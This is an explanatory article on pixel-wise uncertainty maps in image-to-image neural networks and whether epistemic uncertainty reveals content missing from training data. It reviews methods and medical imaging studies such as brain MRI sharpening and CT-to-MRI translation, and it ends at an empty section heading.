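# Pixel-wise uncertainty maps for image generators, and whether they show what was missing from the training data

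## What an uncertainty map is and how it is computed

An image-to-image model takes one image and outputs another, such as a sharper version of the input or the same scene as a different instrument would record it. *Uncertainty-Aware Regularization for Image-to-Image Translation* (Vats, Farup and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from endoscopy. Doctors examining the gut can switch to narrowband imaging, a mode that makes abnormal tissue easier to see. If nobody used it during the procedure, a model that translates ordinary frames into narrowband ones could supply a substitute afterwards. Other models turn a plain CT scan into the scan that a contrast agent would have produced, or a photograph into a map of distances.

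Nearly all of these models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually requires pairs of images, each made up of an input and its correct output. It changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones, pixel by pixel.

The input seldom determines a single possible output. Many different sharp images would give the same blurred one, for example, but the network still outputs only one picture. It fills in whatever the input leaves open using regularities in the training images, which its weights encode. These regularities form the model's learned prior, named after the Bayesian term for the probability one assigns before seeing the evidence. Some systems store the prior as an explicit probability distribution, and their uncertainty is then the spread of images that remain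 plausible after a measurement. In most networks the prior exists only implicitly, in the weights. Both kinds of prior can mislead. A network trained only on healthy brains may show healthy tissue where there is a tumour, and the result will look like a good scan. Researchers call realistic-looking content that the true image does not contain a hallucination.

An uncertainty map is a second image, the same size as the output, in which each pixel's value is the model's estimated uncertainty at that spot. Bright usually means uncertain. A common claim about these maps is that if the training data contained no examples of some kind of object, the map will be bright wherever that object appears. Supporting this claim requires showing both that the region is bright and that the missing examples are the reason, since blur, sensor noise and sharp edges also brighten maps.

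### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) applied the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which engineers already used, to image models. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training examples would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data, so it would shrink with more examples of the right kind.

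The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrate the first with a ruler. Repeated measurements of a table differ slightly because the eye and the markings never line up in quite the same way, and taking more readings does not reduce the scatter. The example for the second is a hypothetical classifier trained on a hundred photographs of dogs and one of a cat. It fails on many cats, and adding more cat photographs fixes the problem.

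Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both occur in images, and both vary from pixel to pixel. Kendall and Gal illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a network that must estimate distance from a photograph of a featureless wall. The photograph doesn't contain enough information to determine the distance, and training on more walls wouldn't change that. Only epistemic uncertainty concerns missing training data, so a test of the claim must distinguish the two.

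The usual way is a short piece of algebra. Take one output pixel and let y be its true value. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. Call one of them w. Given the input image, it yields a predicted value μ(w) and a predicted noise variance σ²(w). Variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

Var(y) = E[y²] − (E[y])²

For a fixed w, the same rule rearranged gives σ²(w) + μ(w)² as the mean of y². Averaging over all the plausible settings gives E[y²] = E[σ²(w)] + E[μ(w)²], and likewise E[y] = E[μ(w)]. Substitute both into the first line:

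Var(y) = E[σ²(w)] + E[μ(w)²] − (E[μ(w)])² = E[σ²(w)] + Var(μ(w))

By the law of total variance, the total variance at a pixel equals the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. The first term is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part, which would be zero if every plausible setting of the weights gave the same prediction.

The algebra is exact, but the labels are accurate only if σ²(w) tracks the noise and the settings of w that one tries cover the plausible ones, and either condition can fail.

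### The variance head

The first term needs a predicted variance. This comes from a variance head, an extra output of the network that gives a second number, σ², for each pixel in addition to its brightness. Datasets don't include correct values of σ² to train this output on, so the network learns to predict it through the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

Assume that the true value y scatters around the prediction μ in a bell curve with variance σ², and write r = y − μ for the error. The probability density of y is then

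p(y) = (1/√(2πσ²)) · exp(−r²/(2σ²))

Training should make the observed values probable, which amounts to making −log p(y) small. Dropping a constant leaves the loss for one pixel:

L = r²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Increasing σ² shrinks the first term and raises the second. Writing v for σ² and differentiating gives dL/dv = −r²/(2v²) + 1/(2v). This is zero at v = r², negative below it and positive above it, so the loss has its only minimum at σ² = r². With an error of 0.1, the best variance is 0.01 and the loss there is −1.80. A variance ten times too small raises the loss to 1.55, while one ten times too large raises it only to −1.10, so the loss penalizes overconfidence much more than excessive caution.

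At test time r is unknown, so the head must compute σ² from the input alone. Suppose a thousand training pixels have such similar surroundings that the head gives them all the same σ². Their summed loss is smallest when σ² equals the mean of their squared errors. The head therefore learns to predict typical error from local appearance, giving a large σ² for hair-thin vessels and a small one for flat background. Anything that made errors large in training raises σ², including noise and structures too fine for the network to reproduce.

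The loss has several versions. Kendall and Gal have the network output log σ², which avoids division by zero. In their experiments they also replaced the bell curve with a Laplace distribution, which uses the absolute error instead of the squared error, because it usually worked better on images. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, keep the bell curve and use a smooth function and a small floor to keep the variance positive. Upadhyay, Chen and Akata (2021), in *Robustness via Uncertainty-aware Cycle Consistency*, and Vats and colleagues have the network predict two numbers per pixel, a scale and a shape, so that the assumed curve can have heavier tails where outliers are common.

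Even so, the loss constrains σ² only on inputs like the training data. For a new kind of object, the variance head's output is an extrapolation. It may be high if the object resembles something that was difficult in training, such as a ragged edge, but it may equally be low. Valdenegro-Toro states as a rule that data uncertainty is valid only inside the training set, and Kendall and Gal found that their aleatoric variance did not rise on images from a different dataset.

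Vats and colleagues are more hopeful. They show that noise too faint to see in the input can badly disturb a variance map even when the translated image hardly changes. To counter this, they add a training penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels in the predicted shape parameter, and they report that it improves the map on unforeseen structures and artefacts. A variance head may therefore flag a new object in practice, but the way it works gives no reason to rely on this. A bright patch in its map is stronger evidence that the pixels resemble difficult training pixels than that their content was missing from the training set.

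### Monte Carlo dropout

Estimating the epistemic term requires several plausible settings of the weights, but ordinary training produces only one. Monte Carlo dropout obtains many from a single network.

Dropout began as a training technique. On each pass the software multiplies the values inside a layer by a random mask of ones and zeros, which switches some units off and keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Practitioners normally remove the masks when training ends. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that one can read repeated passes with the masks left on as approximate samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the training data. The procedure is then simple:

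1. Train the network with dropout.
2. Feed it the same test image T times, drawing a fresh mask each time.
3. At every pixel, take the mean of the T outputs as the prediction.
4. Take the variance of the T outputs as the epistemic uncertainty.

Kendall and Gal introduced the method that combines dropout sampling with the variance head. Each pass t returns a prediction ŷₜ and a variance σ̂ₜ². The mean of the σ̂ₜ² is the aleatoric map, and the variance of the ŷₜ is the epistemic map. Their sum is the total uncertainty, as in the law of total variance, with expectations replaced by averages over passes. Kendall and Gal used a dropout probability of 0.2 and 50 passes. Upadhyay and colleagues applied the method to image translation, also with 50 passes and the same definition of total uncertainty.

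Kendall and Gal's depth-estimation maps show why the claim is appealing. The aleatoric map was bright at object boundaries, on reflective surfaces and at large distances. The epistemic map was brighter on things that were rare in the training set, such as people in one indoor scene. In an outdoor dataset whose laser scanner provided no depths beyond 70 metres, regions past that distance dominated the epistemic map. The outdoor example is stronger evidence, because the network had no correct depths to learn from in those regions. The indoor example is a single scene, and people have awkward shapes as well as being rare, so it can't show whether rarity or difficulty made the map brighter.

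Another of Kendall and Gal's results suggests that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate cleanly. They ranked pixels by uncertainty and found that accuracy improved as they removed the most uncertain ones. The accuracy curves were very similar for a model with only a variance head and a model with only dropout. They interpret this to mean that when a model represents only one kind of uncertainty, that estimate partly compensates for the missing one. A map labelled "epistemic" may therefore also reflect a good deal of ordinary noise in the data.

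Lakshminarayanan and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about dropout. They point out that any sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the training data, but developers often choose the dropout rate without using the data. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an average over many networks that share weights. Valdenegro-Toro's comparison on a toy problem, a noisy sine wave, gives the doubt some support. As the training set grew, the spread from an ensemble of separate networks clearly shrank, while the spread from dropout stayed about the same. An estimate that doesn't respond to the amount of training data is poorly suited to detecting missing data. However, one toy problem doesn't show that dropout fails for images, and in Valdenegro-Toro's companion test on classification, the dropout uncertainty did fall.

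### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the more direct method of training several networks and comparing them. The networks share an architecture and a training set but differ in their random starting weights and in the random order of the training examples. The recommended default is five networks. They end up with different weights but similar accuracy. At test time, each network processes the image once. The mean of their outputs is the prediction, and the variance of their outputs is the epistemic map. If the networks also have variance heads, the total variance is again the mean of the predicted variances plus the variance of the outputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave this sum a few months before Kendall and Gal did, but used it as a single figure and did not interpret its two parts as two kinds of uncertainty.

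The members of a standard ensemble all train on exactly the same images, so the same objects are missing from every member's training data. Training each member on a different random resample has been tried, but it made performance worse. The usual kind of resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks do better with more.

Ensemble members agree on a familiar input because training pushed them all towards the same correct answer. On an unfamiliar input, their answers may differ because training did not push them towards a common one. But training did not push them apart either, and their shared architecture, loss and dataset can lead them all to extend their rules to new cases in the same way.

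Suppose every smooth grey patch in the training inputs corresponded to healthy tissue in the training outputs. Each network will probably learn some version of the rule "smooth grey in, healthy tissue out". If a tumour then looks smooth and grey in the input, all the networks will apply that rule and their outputs will agree. If the tumour looked mottled instead, the networks might combine several partly relevant rules in different proportions and produce different pictures. Disagreement therefore measures how far the training data left the answer open among the particular networks that were trained. It often increases with an input's distance from the training data, but it is not a measure of that distance.

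Some methods measure directly how far a new input is from the training data. Valdenegro-Toro describes two that use a single network and check how close the input's internal features are to those of the training images. Both need a safeguard during training, because a network can otherwise map a new object to nearly the same features as a very different, familiar one.

### Four networks at three pixels

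An invented example shows what the calculation can and cannot detect. Four networks, trained separately on the same data, predict the brightness of three pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The first pixel shows a type of tissue that was common in the training data. The other two are on an object of a type that did not appear in the training data.

| Pixel | Four predictions | Mean | True value | Epistemic variance |
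|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tissue | 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00005 |
| New object, networks scatter | 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.0525 |
| New object, networks coincide | 0.30, 0.31, 0.29, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.00005 |

At the familiar pixel, the deviations from the mean are 0, 0.01, −0.01 and 0. Their squares sum to 0.0002, and dividing by the four networks gives a variance of 0.00005. At the second pixel, the deviations are −0.35, 0.25, −0.05 and 0.15. Their squares sum to 0.21, so the variance is 0.0525, about a thousand times larger. Some researchers divide by one less than the number of networks, which would give 0.07, but this scales every pixel by the same factor, so the map looks the same. The claim holds in this example, since the networks disagree about the new object and the map is bright there.

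At the third pixel, all four networks make the same error of 0.50. This is twice the error of the mean prediction at the second pixel, yet the variance is exactly the same as for familiar tissue, so the map stays dark. Variance heads may not help. If each one outputs 0.0004 here, as it might for ordinary smooth tissue, the total variance is 0.00045, which corresponds to an expected error of about 0.02, less than a twentieth of the actual error. Adding more networks of the same kind would not help either if they share the same bias.

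Siddiqui, Friebel and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* that "a model can be confidently wrong". They worked with models that translate images of mouse liver in a routine stain into a second stain that marks collagen. For each of six model families, they trained ten networks and used the pixel-wise variance across their outputs as the uncertainty map. The two stains came from different slices of tissue, so no exact correct answer existed. As a proxy for error, they translated each image into the other stain and back, then compared the result with the original.

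For five of the families, the average uncertainty of an image tile correlated moderately with this error, at 0.50 to 0.66. All five were generative adversarial networks, which train against a second network that tries to distinguish their outputs from real images. The sixth was a diffusion model, which builds images by removing noise step by step, and its correlation was −0.03. No family did meaningfully well at indicating which part of a tile was wrong. This counts against pixel-wise maps, although round-trip error is an imperfect measure and the test tiles did not deliberately include new objects.

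The same experiment also shows disagreement that has little to do with missing data. One of the five adversarial families had a higher typical variance than the others. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute this to style: the networks placed the collagen consistently but coloured it differently, because the training objective did not specify the colour. More images of the same kind might not resolve that disagreement. An epistemic map can therefore be bright because the task is underdetermined, and it can fail to show mistakes that all the networks share.

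### AUROC and calibration

Tests of uncertainty maps often use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

In the three-pixel example above, the two pixels on the new object are the positives and the familiar pixel is the negative. The scattered pixel ranks above the familiar pixel, which counts as 1, and the dark pixel ties with the familiar pixel, which counts as ½. The AUROC is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75, which looks respectable even though the map misses half of the object.

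Uncertainty can also be misleading for some whole images even when the overall score is high. Valdenegro-Toro trained a classifier with dropout on handwritten digits, then tested it on pictures of clothing. Uncertainty separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.97, but some of the clothes received very low uncertainty and some malformed digits received high uncertainty. Telling whole images of clothing from digits is also easier than detecting a small unfamiliar object in an otherwise normal scan.

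The result of a pixel-wise test also depends on what counts as a positive. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate contrast-enhanced CT scans. In its pixel-wise test, a positive is a pixel where the model got the outline of the blood-filled channel in the aorta wrong. The test counts only pixels in the region of the aorta, which is sensible because a large area of easy background would inflate the score. This tests whether uncertainty finds errors, but not whether it finds objects that were missing from the training data, because most errors occur on familiar anatomy.

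A model is calibrated if its predicted uncertainty matches how often, or by how much, it is wrong. If it predicts a normal distribution, for example, the true value should fall within one standard deviation of the mean about 68% of the time. Multiplying every variance in a calibrated model's map by 100 would make the uncertainty far too large but leave the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the uncertainties are ranked.

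Good calibration on ordinary test images does not carry over to new objects. The variance-head loss rewards an accurate σ² on average over the training distribution, and an object that never occurs there contributes nothing to that average. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat calibration and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as two things to check separately. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces 2019 experiments by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration got steadily worse as they corrupted the test images more severely. Ensembles also got worse, though less than the other methods.

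### Estimators in use in 2025 and 2026

The methods from 2016 and 2017 are still standard. Ou and colleagues compare six estimators that fairly represent current practice for generated images: deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, test-time augmentation, and three that rely on how diffusion models work. Test-time augmentation runs slightly transformed copies of the image through the unchanged network and measures how much the outputs vary. This tests sensitivity to the input, so its connection with missing training data is looser than that of deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout.

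Work on segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a category, uses much the same tools. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) combines one model with four techniques: Monte Carlo dropout, test-time augmentation, ensembles whose members share part of their network, and evidential learning, which trains a network to output a distribution over category probabilities directly. The paper calls full deep ensembles a gold standard, citing comparisons from 2019 to 2025.

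Alternatives to ensembles remain in use because ensembles take longer to run. In the experiments of *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a five-member ensemble took roughly four times as long as a single model with Monte Carlo dropout. However, the dropout maps marked large areas as somewhat uncertain and did not show precisely where the errors were, a drawback for anyone who wants to identify a particular object from the map. Siddiqui and colleagues chose ensembles over dropout because of earlier calibration work on image translation trained without matched pairs. Ou and colleagues, who used a different kind of model, rank dropout among the best of the six methods they compared. The choice evidently depends on the model and the task.

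Tests have supported the estimators better than the division into two maps. HyperDiff, one of the methods that Ou and colleagues test, uses a second network to generate many plausible sets of weights and outputs separate aleatoric and epistemic maps. In the region of the aorta, the two maps ranked pixels almost identically, with a correlation of 0.962, and they performed about equally well in every test. Ou and colleagues therefore report only the epistemic map.

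## A brain-scan sharpening model trained only on healthy people

An older set of brain-scan experiments produced epistemic and aleatoric maps that clearly differed, unlike the two maps in Ou and colleagues' test, and some of the scans contained objects missing from the training data. In *Bayesian Image Quality Transfer with CNNs*, Tanno, Worrall and colleagues (2017) trained a network on healthy brains, ran it on a scan of a patient with a brain tumour, and found high uncertainty on the tumour.

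That first result was one picture from a model with eight training subjects, and its map showed only total uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning for Safer Neuroimage Enhancement* (Tanno, Worrall and colleagues, 2019) raised the number of training subjects to 16, mapped the two kinds of uncertainty separately, and added test scans with a benign cyst and with multiple sclerosis lesions. The networks behind the maps had three layers each, which is tiny by current standards, but the experiments are still worth following closely, mainly because of the cyst.

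### The task and the two networks

Diffusion MRI measures how freely water moves through tissue. The scanner takes many images of the same brain, each sensitive to movement along one direction. Software then summarises the measurements at every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as six numbers, the diffusion tensor, and calculates two simpler quantities from it. Mean diffusivity is the average rate of movement over all directions and is highest in fluid. Fractional anisotropy is how strongly movement favours one direction and is high in bundles of nerve fibres. The most detailed scans take about an hour, which is too long for most hospitals, so a network that sharpens a quick, coarse scan would be useful.

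The training scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a research collection of unusually sharp images of adults aged 22 to 36. Tanno and colleagues blurred and downsampled these scans to half their resolution, then trained the network to recover the originals. For each block of 5 × 5 × 5 coarse voxels, the network predicts the 2 × 2 × 2 fine voxels that replace the central one. A coarse voxel is 2.5 mm wide, so each prediction depends only on a cube of tissue 12.5 mm across.

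They trained two networks of the same design side by side instead of adding a variance head to one network. The mean network predicts the sharp image, and the covariance network predicts the variance of the error. The variance-head loss gives little weight to errors where the predicted variance is large, so the pair made errors about 14% larger than a plain network's near the brain's outer edge, where prediction is harder. Its errors deep inside the brain were slightly smaller. Adding the second ingredient, variational dropout, brought the edge errors back to the plain network's level.

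### Variational dropout

Variational dropout adds random noise to the weights and, instead of using a preset rate, learns how much noise each should have. Every weight w follows its own bell curve:

w ~ N(η, αη²)

Here η is the weight's average value and α is its dropout rate. If η = 2 and α = 0.25, the variance is 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the weight mostly falls between 1 and 3. Training adjusts η and α together to minimise a sum of two terms:

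(average prediction loss under noisy weights) + (distance of the bell curves from a prior)

The first term pushes α down for any weight whose noise spoils predictions on the training images. The second term, with the prior that Tanno and colleagues chose, pushes α up. Weights that matter for those predictions therefore end up nearly fixed, while weights that hardly affect them stay noisy. An object missing from the training data may send a strong signal through the noisy weights and scatter the outputs, which could brighten the epistemic map.

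Under the same formula, extreme brightness or darkness alone could also raise the epistemic uncertainty, at least in the first layer. When a noisy weight multiplies an input value x, the product has variance αη²x², so doubling x quadruples the variance, whatever the training set contained. The software rescales every scan so that its average value is zero, which puts both very bright and very dark values far from zero.

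To make the maps, Tanno and colleagues drew 200 settings of the weights. For each setting, they drew 10 tensor images from the predicted bell curves and computed mean diffusivity in each. The average variance within the sets of ten gives the aleatoric map, and the variance between the sets' averages gives the epistemic map. Sampling images makes it possible to split the uncertainty of quantities such as fractional anisotropy, which depend on the tensor in a complicated way. However, the average of ten draws still has a tenth of the noise variance of a single draw, so a small amount of aleatoric uncertainty is counted in the epistemic map unless the calculation corrects for it.

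### Finding errors in healthy brains

Before testing abnormal scans, Tanno and colleagues checked whether total uncertainty could find errors in healthy ones. They called a voxel "risky" if its error in mean diffusivity exceeded a fixed threshold, and "safe" otherwise. Risky voxels made up 17.5% of the total and lay mostly at the outer boundary of the brain and in the cerebrospinal fluid. They used the 16 training subjects to pick the uncertainty cutoff that best separated risky from safe voxels, then applied it to new people's scans.

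The harder of the two test sets came from the Lifespan project. Its subjects were 45 to 75 years old, and the scans used a shorter protocol with larger voxels. The cutoff caught 96% of the risky voxels there, but it also flagged safe ones, and Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that the warning is aggressive. How much this matters depends on how many safe voxels it flags. In a sample of 1,000 voxels with 175 risky ones, the cutoff would catch 168 of the risky voxels. If it also flagged a fifth of the 825 safe voxels (an invented figure), it would add 165 false alarms, and about half of all the flagged voxels would be safe.

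The 96% figure is good evidence that the map finds errors under a moderate change of age and protocol, but much weaker evidence that it reveals objects missing from the training data. Brain edges and fluid are hard to sharpen in anyone's scan, so a map that always marked them as uncertain would catch most risky voxels without responding to anything unfamiliar.

In the journal version of the study, *Uncertainty modelling in deep learning for safer neuroimage enhancement* (2021), Tanno, Worrall and colleagues add that uncertainty correlated strongly with the predicted brightness of the image. They expected this because the errors also correlated with brightness, but they note exceptions, such as an area of grey matter where mean diffusivity was higher but uncertainty was lower. They say they set out to test how useful the uncertainty is and left its accuracy for later work.

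### The cyst

One test subject from the Human Connectome Project had a small arachnoid cyst, a harmless pocket of fluid, in the middle of the brain towards the back. The scan used the same protocol as the training data. Tanno and colleagues also had the sharp original, so they could measure the error directly.

Inside the cyst, the error was low and aleatoric uncertainty was low compared with the cyst's boundary, but epistemic uncertainty was high. Their explanation is that the interior is easy to sharpen because it is nearly uniform, so each fine voxel should have about the same value as the coarse voxel it came from. But uniform regions like this are scarce in healthy brains, so the training data leave the relevant weights poorly determined.

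Separating the maps was useful here, because neither an aleatoric map alone nor an error map would have shown that the cyst's interior was unusual. The result also shows that a region can be bright on the epistemic map and still be accurate. The 200 weight settings disagreed more inside the cyst than in ordinary tissue, but their average was accurate.

The disagreement was small in absolute terms. Tanno and colleagues drew the error and aleatoric maps on the same scale, but drew the epistemic map on a scale one-fifth as large to make its pattern visible. Where the aleatoric and epistemic maps look equally bright, the aleatoric uncertainty is five times as large. Most of the total uncertainty in this scan was aleatoric, so a single combined map, like the one in the 2017 paper, would probably have shown the rim of the cyst and little of its interior.

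The network processes cubes 12.5 mm across, so it has no access to the cyst's overall shape. Inside the cyst, it receives a cube of plain fluid. Every healthy brain has fluid-filled chambers, but a cube with little or no tissue is probably rare. Tanno and colleagues note as a limitation in the journal version that both kinds of uncertainty come purely from the statistics of local patches. The bright interior is therefore evidence that patches like this were rare in training, but concluding that cysts were missing requires outside knowledge of what the training set contained.

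The cyst may be bright in the epistemic map partly or wholly because of its extreme input values, rather than because cysts were missing from the training data. Fluid has very high mean diffusivity, and noise in the weights grows with extreme input values. Comparing the cyst with the fluid chambers of the same brain would test this. If the cyst were clearly brighter in the epistemic map than equally diffusive fluid elsewhere, extreme values could not be the whole reason. The study gives no figures for that comparison. Leakage from the aleatoric part is an unlikely explanation, because aleatoric uncertainty was low in the cyst's interior. The cyst is still the best evidence in the study, but it is a single example judged by eye.

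### Tumour and multiple sclerosis

The patients' scans are closer to what a hospital would want to use such a model on. The first patient had a glioma, a tumour that grows from the brain's supporting cells, with swelling (oedema) in the tissue around it. The epistemic map marked the tumour's core and speckled artefacts in the input. The aleatoric map was bright across both the core and the oedema.

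A neurologist had outlined the lesions in the patient with multiple sclerosis. Epistemic uncertainty was high across a large part of them, while aleatoric uncertainty was concentrated along the borders between brain structures and fluid. When Tanno and colleagues reused the cutoff from the healthy brains, the warning map covered large parts of the abnormal tissue in both patients.

| | Cyst | Tumour | Multiple sclerosis |
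|---|---|---|---|
| Scan protocol | Same as training | Different | Different |
| Sharp original to compare with | Yes | No | No |
| Epistemic map bright | Interior | Core, speckle artefacts | Much of the lesions |
| Aleatoric map bright | Boundary more than interior | Core and oedema | Borders with fluid |

The tumour result fits the claim about missing data less well than the cyst result does. The healthy training set contained neither oedema nor tumour core, yet the epistemic map highlighted only the core. The aleatoric map, which in theory should not reflect missing data, highlighted both, plausibly because the covariance network was trained only on healthy brains and was extrapolating. Its high values happen to be helpful here, but they don't show that tumours are inherently ambiguous to sharpen. Some of the aleatoric uncertainty may also have leaked into the epistemic map over the core.

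Artefacts like the speckle were also missing from the training data, so marking them is consistent with the claim that the map shows what was missing. But this is unhelpful for a doctor, because the map marks disease and scan flaws in the same way.

The main weakness of the patient experiments is that the patients' scans differed from the training scans in both anatomy and scanning conditions. The training scans used a diffusion weighting of 1,000 s/mm², a setting that controls how strongly the movement of water affects the signal. The tumour scans used 700 and the multiple sclerosis scans 1,200. Both also had input voxels of 2 mm instead of 2.5 mm, and more noise. Any of these scanning differences could make the predictions from different weight samples diverge, even in a healthy brain.

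The rest of each patient's brain serves as a partial control, because it went through the same scanner. A change of protocol that affected all tissue equally would brighten the whole map and leave the tumour no brighter than its surroundings. But protocols affect some tissues more than others. Changing the diffusion weighting affects the signal from freely moving water differently from the signal from water trapped among fibres, and diseased tissue often differs from healthy tissue in how freely its water moves. Scanning healthy volunteers with the hospital protocols would have shown how much of the pattern comes from the scanner, though scanning the patients with the training protocol would have been better.

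Tanno and colleagues also couldn't check whether the bright regions were wrong, because the hospital scans were themselves the coarse images and no sharper version existed. They report that the sharpened images had no noticeable artefacts, but this doesn't rule out a mistake that looks plausible.

There is some evidence against the brightness explanation, at least for the lesions. In the journal version, epistemic uncertainty was as high in the lesions as in the central fluid of the brain, or higher, although the fluid has much higher mean diffusivity. If extreme values alone produced the epistemic map, the fluid should have been clearly brighter than the lesions. Because this comparison is within one scan, it also reduces the worry about protocol, though it doesn't remove it.

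### Training on more healthy patches

If the epistemic map reflects limited data, training on more data should lower the uncertainty it shows. Tanno and colleagues trained the model on datasets of different sizes and applied each version to the subject with the cyst. Epistemic uncertainty shrank as the training set grew, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same. The journal version supports these maps with averages over all test subjects. For each training-set size, Tanno and colleagues trained ten models on different random selections of patches from the same 16 people.

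They also tried dropout with a fixed rate, and the epistemic part hardly changed with the amount of data. They suggest that the preset rate largely determines the spread of the outputs, which would also fit Valdenegro-Toro's result on the sine wave. With variational dropout, more data gives the prediction loss more weight against the prior, so noise is penalized more heavily and the learned rates fall.

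Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for the claim about missing objects. The larger training sets contained more patches of healthy brain but no additional kinds of anatomy. Each learned rate belongs to a weight, and the same weights process healthy tissue and cysts. More healthy data can therefore lower the rates and darken the map on a cyst, even though the training set still contains no cysts. It is unclear whether this happened, because the reported decline is for whole maps and whole brains.

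The decisive experiment would be to add patients to the training set and check whether the bright regions fade. Tanno and colleagues named this as future work in 2019. In 2021 they also proposed adding simulated lesions of controlled size and shape to scans, which would change the anatomy but not the protocol.

### SIINR, a 2026 method for the same task

Recent work on sharpening diffusion MRI still reports uncertainty near lesions, though the uncertainty can come from a different source. *SIINR* (Hendriks, Consagra and colleagues, 2026) makes the 6 mm slices of hospital scans four times thinner. A U-Net, a standard image-to-image network, first learns to sharpen from research scans of 428 people. A second network is then fitted from scratch to each new scan. It takes a position in the brain and outputs the diffusion signal there. It is fitted to stay close to the U-Net's sharp image and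 to reproduce the measured thick slices when its output is averaged over them.

The uncertainty comes from the second network only. Hendriks and colleagues treat the weights of its last layer as random and compute their posterior distribution given the measurements in that one scan. Leaving out the measurement directions, the variance of the signal at position v has the form

f(v)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ f(v), with Λ = P + (1/σₑ²) Σᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ

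where f(v) is the list of values that the fitted network feeds into its last layer at v, fᵢ is the average of those values over thick voxel i, σₑ² is the measurement noise, and P comes from a prior on the weights. The variance is large where the scan's own measurements constrain the last layer poorly. The 428 people appear nowhere in the formula. They influence it only indirectly, because the U-Net's output helps to shape f during the fit. The U-Net's weights have no variance of their own, so if the U-Net had learned a wrong rule for lesions, nothing in this calculation would measure its unfamiliarity with them.

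Hendriks and colleagues write that such uncertainty depends on the scan's quality and its similarity to the training set. The formula directly covers only scan quality.

Their maps show the coefficient of variation, which is the spread divided by the mean, so anything that lowers the mean brightens the map. A spread of 0.02 gives 5% around a mean of 0.4, but 20% around a mean of 0.1. In a patient with multiple sclerosis, uncertainty in the apparent diffusion coefficient (essentially mean diffusivity) was high in dark patches right beside the lesions, where the sharpened values were low. Uncertainty in fractional anisotropy was high mostly in grey matter, which Hendriks and colleagues attribute to the low anisotropy there. Missing data can't be the reason, because grey matter is in every training scan. Oedema also has low anisotropy, and it was bright in the same kind of map in a second patient,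 who had a frontal lobe lesion.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of the core of that frontal lesion. The results section describes the model as confident about the diffusion coefficient there, while the figure caption and the discussion describe the core as uncertain. Even if the model was confident, that wouldn't show it was right. *Uncertainty-Aware 3D Residual Wavelet Diffusion for Ultra Low-Field MRI Super-Resolution* (2026), which sharpens scans from scanners with weak magnets, says that high spread in its own maps identifies regions that the measurement constrains poorly. It warns that low spread doesn't guarantee that the anatomy is right, because structures that vary little between people yield similar samples anyway.

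SIINR could still reveal missing training data in another way. If the U-Net invents something that contradicts the thick slices, the second network's output has to be a compromise between the two. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that this conflict might appear in the uncertainty map or in the difference between the two networks' outputs. They saw no large hallucinations in their experiments, so they could not test this.

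## A CT-to-MRI translator that uses uncertainty to find abnormal tissue

Tanno and colleagues used bright regions of the uncertainty map to flag possible errors in the sharpened image, while Reinhold, He and colleagues used them to search for disease in *Finding novelty with uncertainty* (2020). They trained a network to translate CT scans of healthy heads into MRI scans, ran it on abnormal heads, and marked the tissue where its uncertainty was unusually high. A companion paper, *Validating Uncertainty in Medical Image Translation* (2020), tests the uncertainty estimates.

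Such a detector needs no examples of disease. This is useful because most detectors learn from scans in which an expert has outlined the lesions, and for many diseases no such collection exists. Reinhold and colleagues started from CT because hospitals take far more CT scans than MRI scans, although abnormal soft tissue is harder to see on CT. Their detector can find abnormal tissue only if the network's uncertainty is high for tissue that was missing from its training data.

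### The network

The data came from 51 people, each with a CT scan and a T1-weighted MRI scan, a common type that shows anatomy. Fifty counted as healthy, and one had an abnormality in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. Reinhold and colleagues trained the model on scans from 45 of the healthy people and kept the other five for validation and testing.

The network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image in steps to take in wide context and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Its two output heads predict the MRI value at each voxel and the variance of that value. Dropout acts on every layer except the heads, at a rate of 0.2, during both training and use. It switches off whole feature maps, the images that pass between layers, because neighbouring values in a map are so similar that removing them one at a time would change little.

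Reinhold and colleagues run each test scan through the network 50 times and use Kendall and Gal's method to compute the epistemic and aleatoric maps from the outputs.

These additions made the translation worse. A plain U-Net trained on the same 45 people produced more accurate MRI scans by several measures. Reinhold and colleagues blame the noise in CT images and the dropout, which leaves each pass with about 20% fewer weights.

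### Dividing epistemic by aleatoric uncertainty

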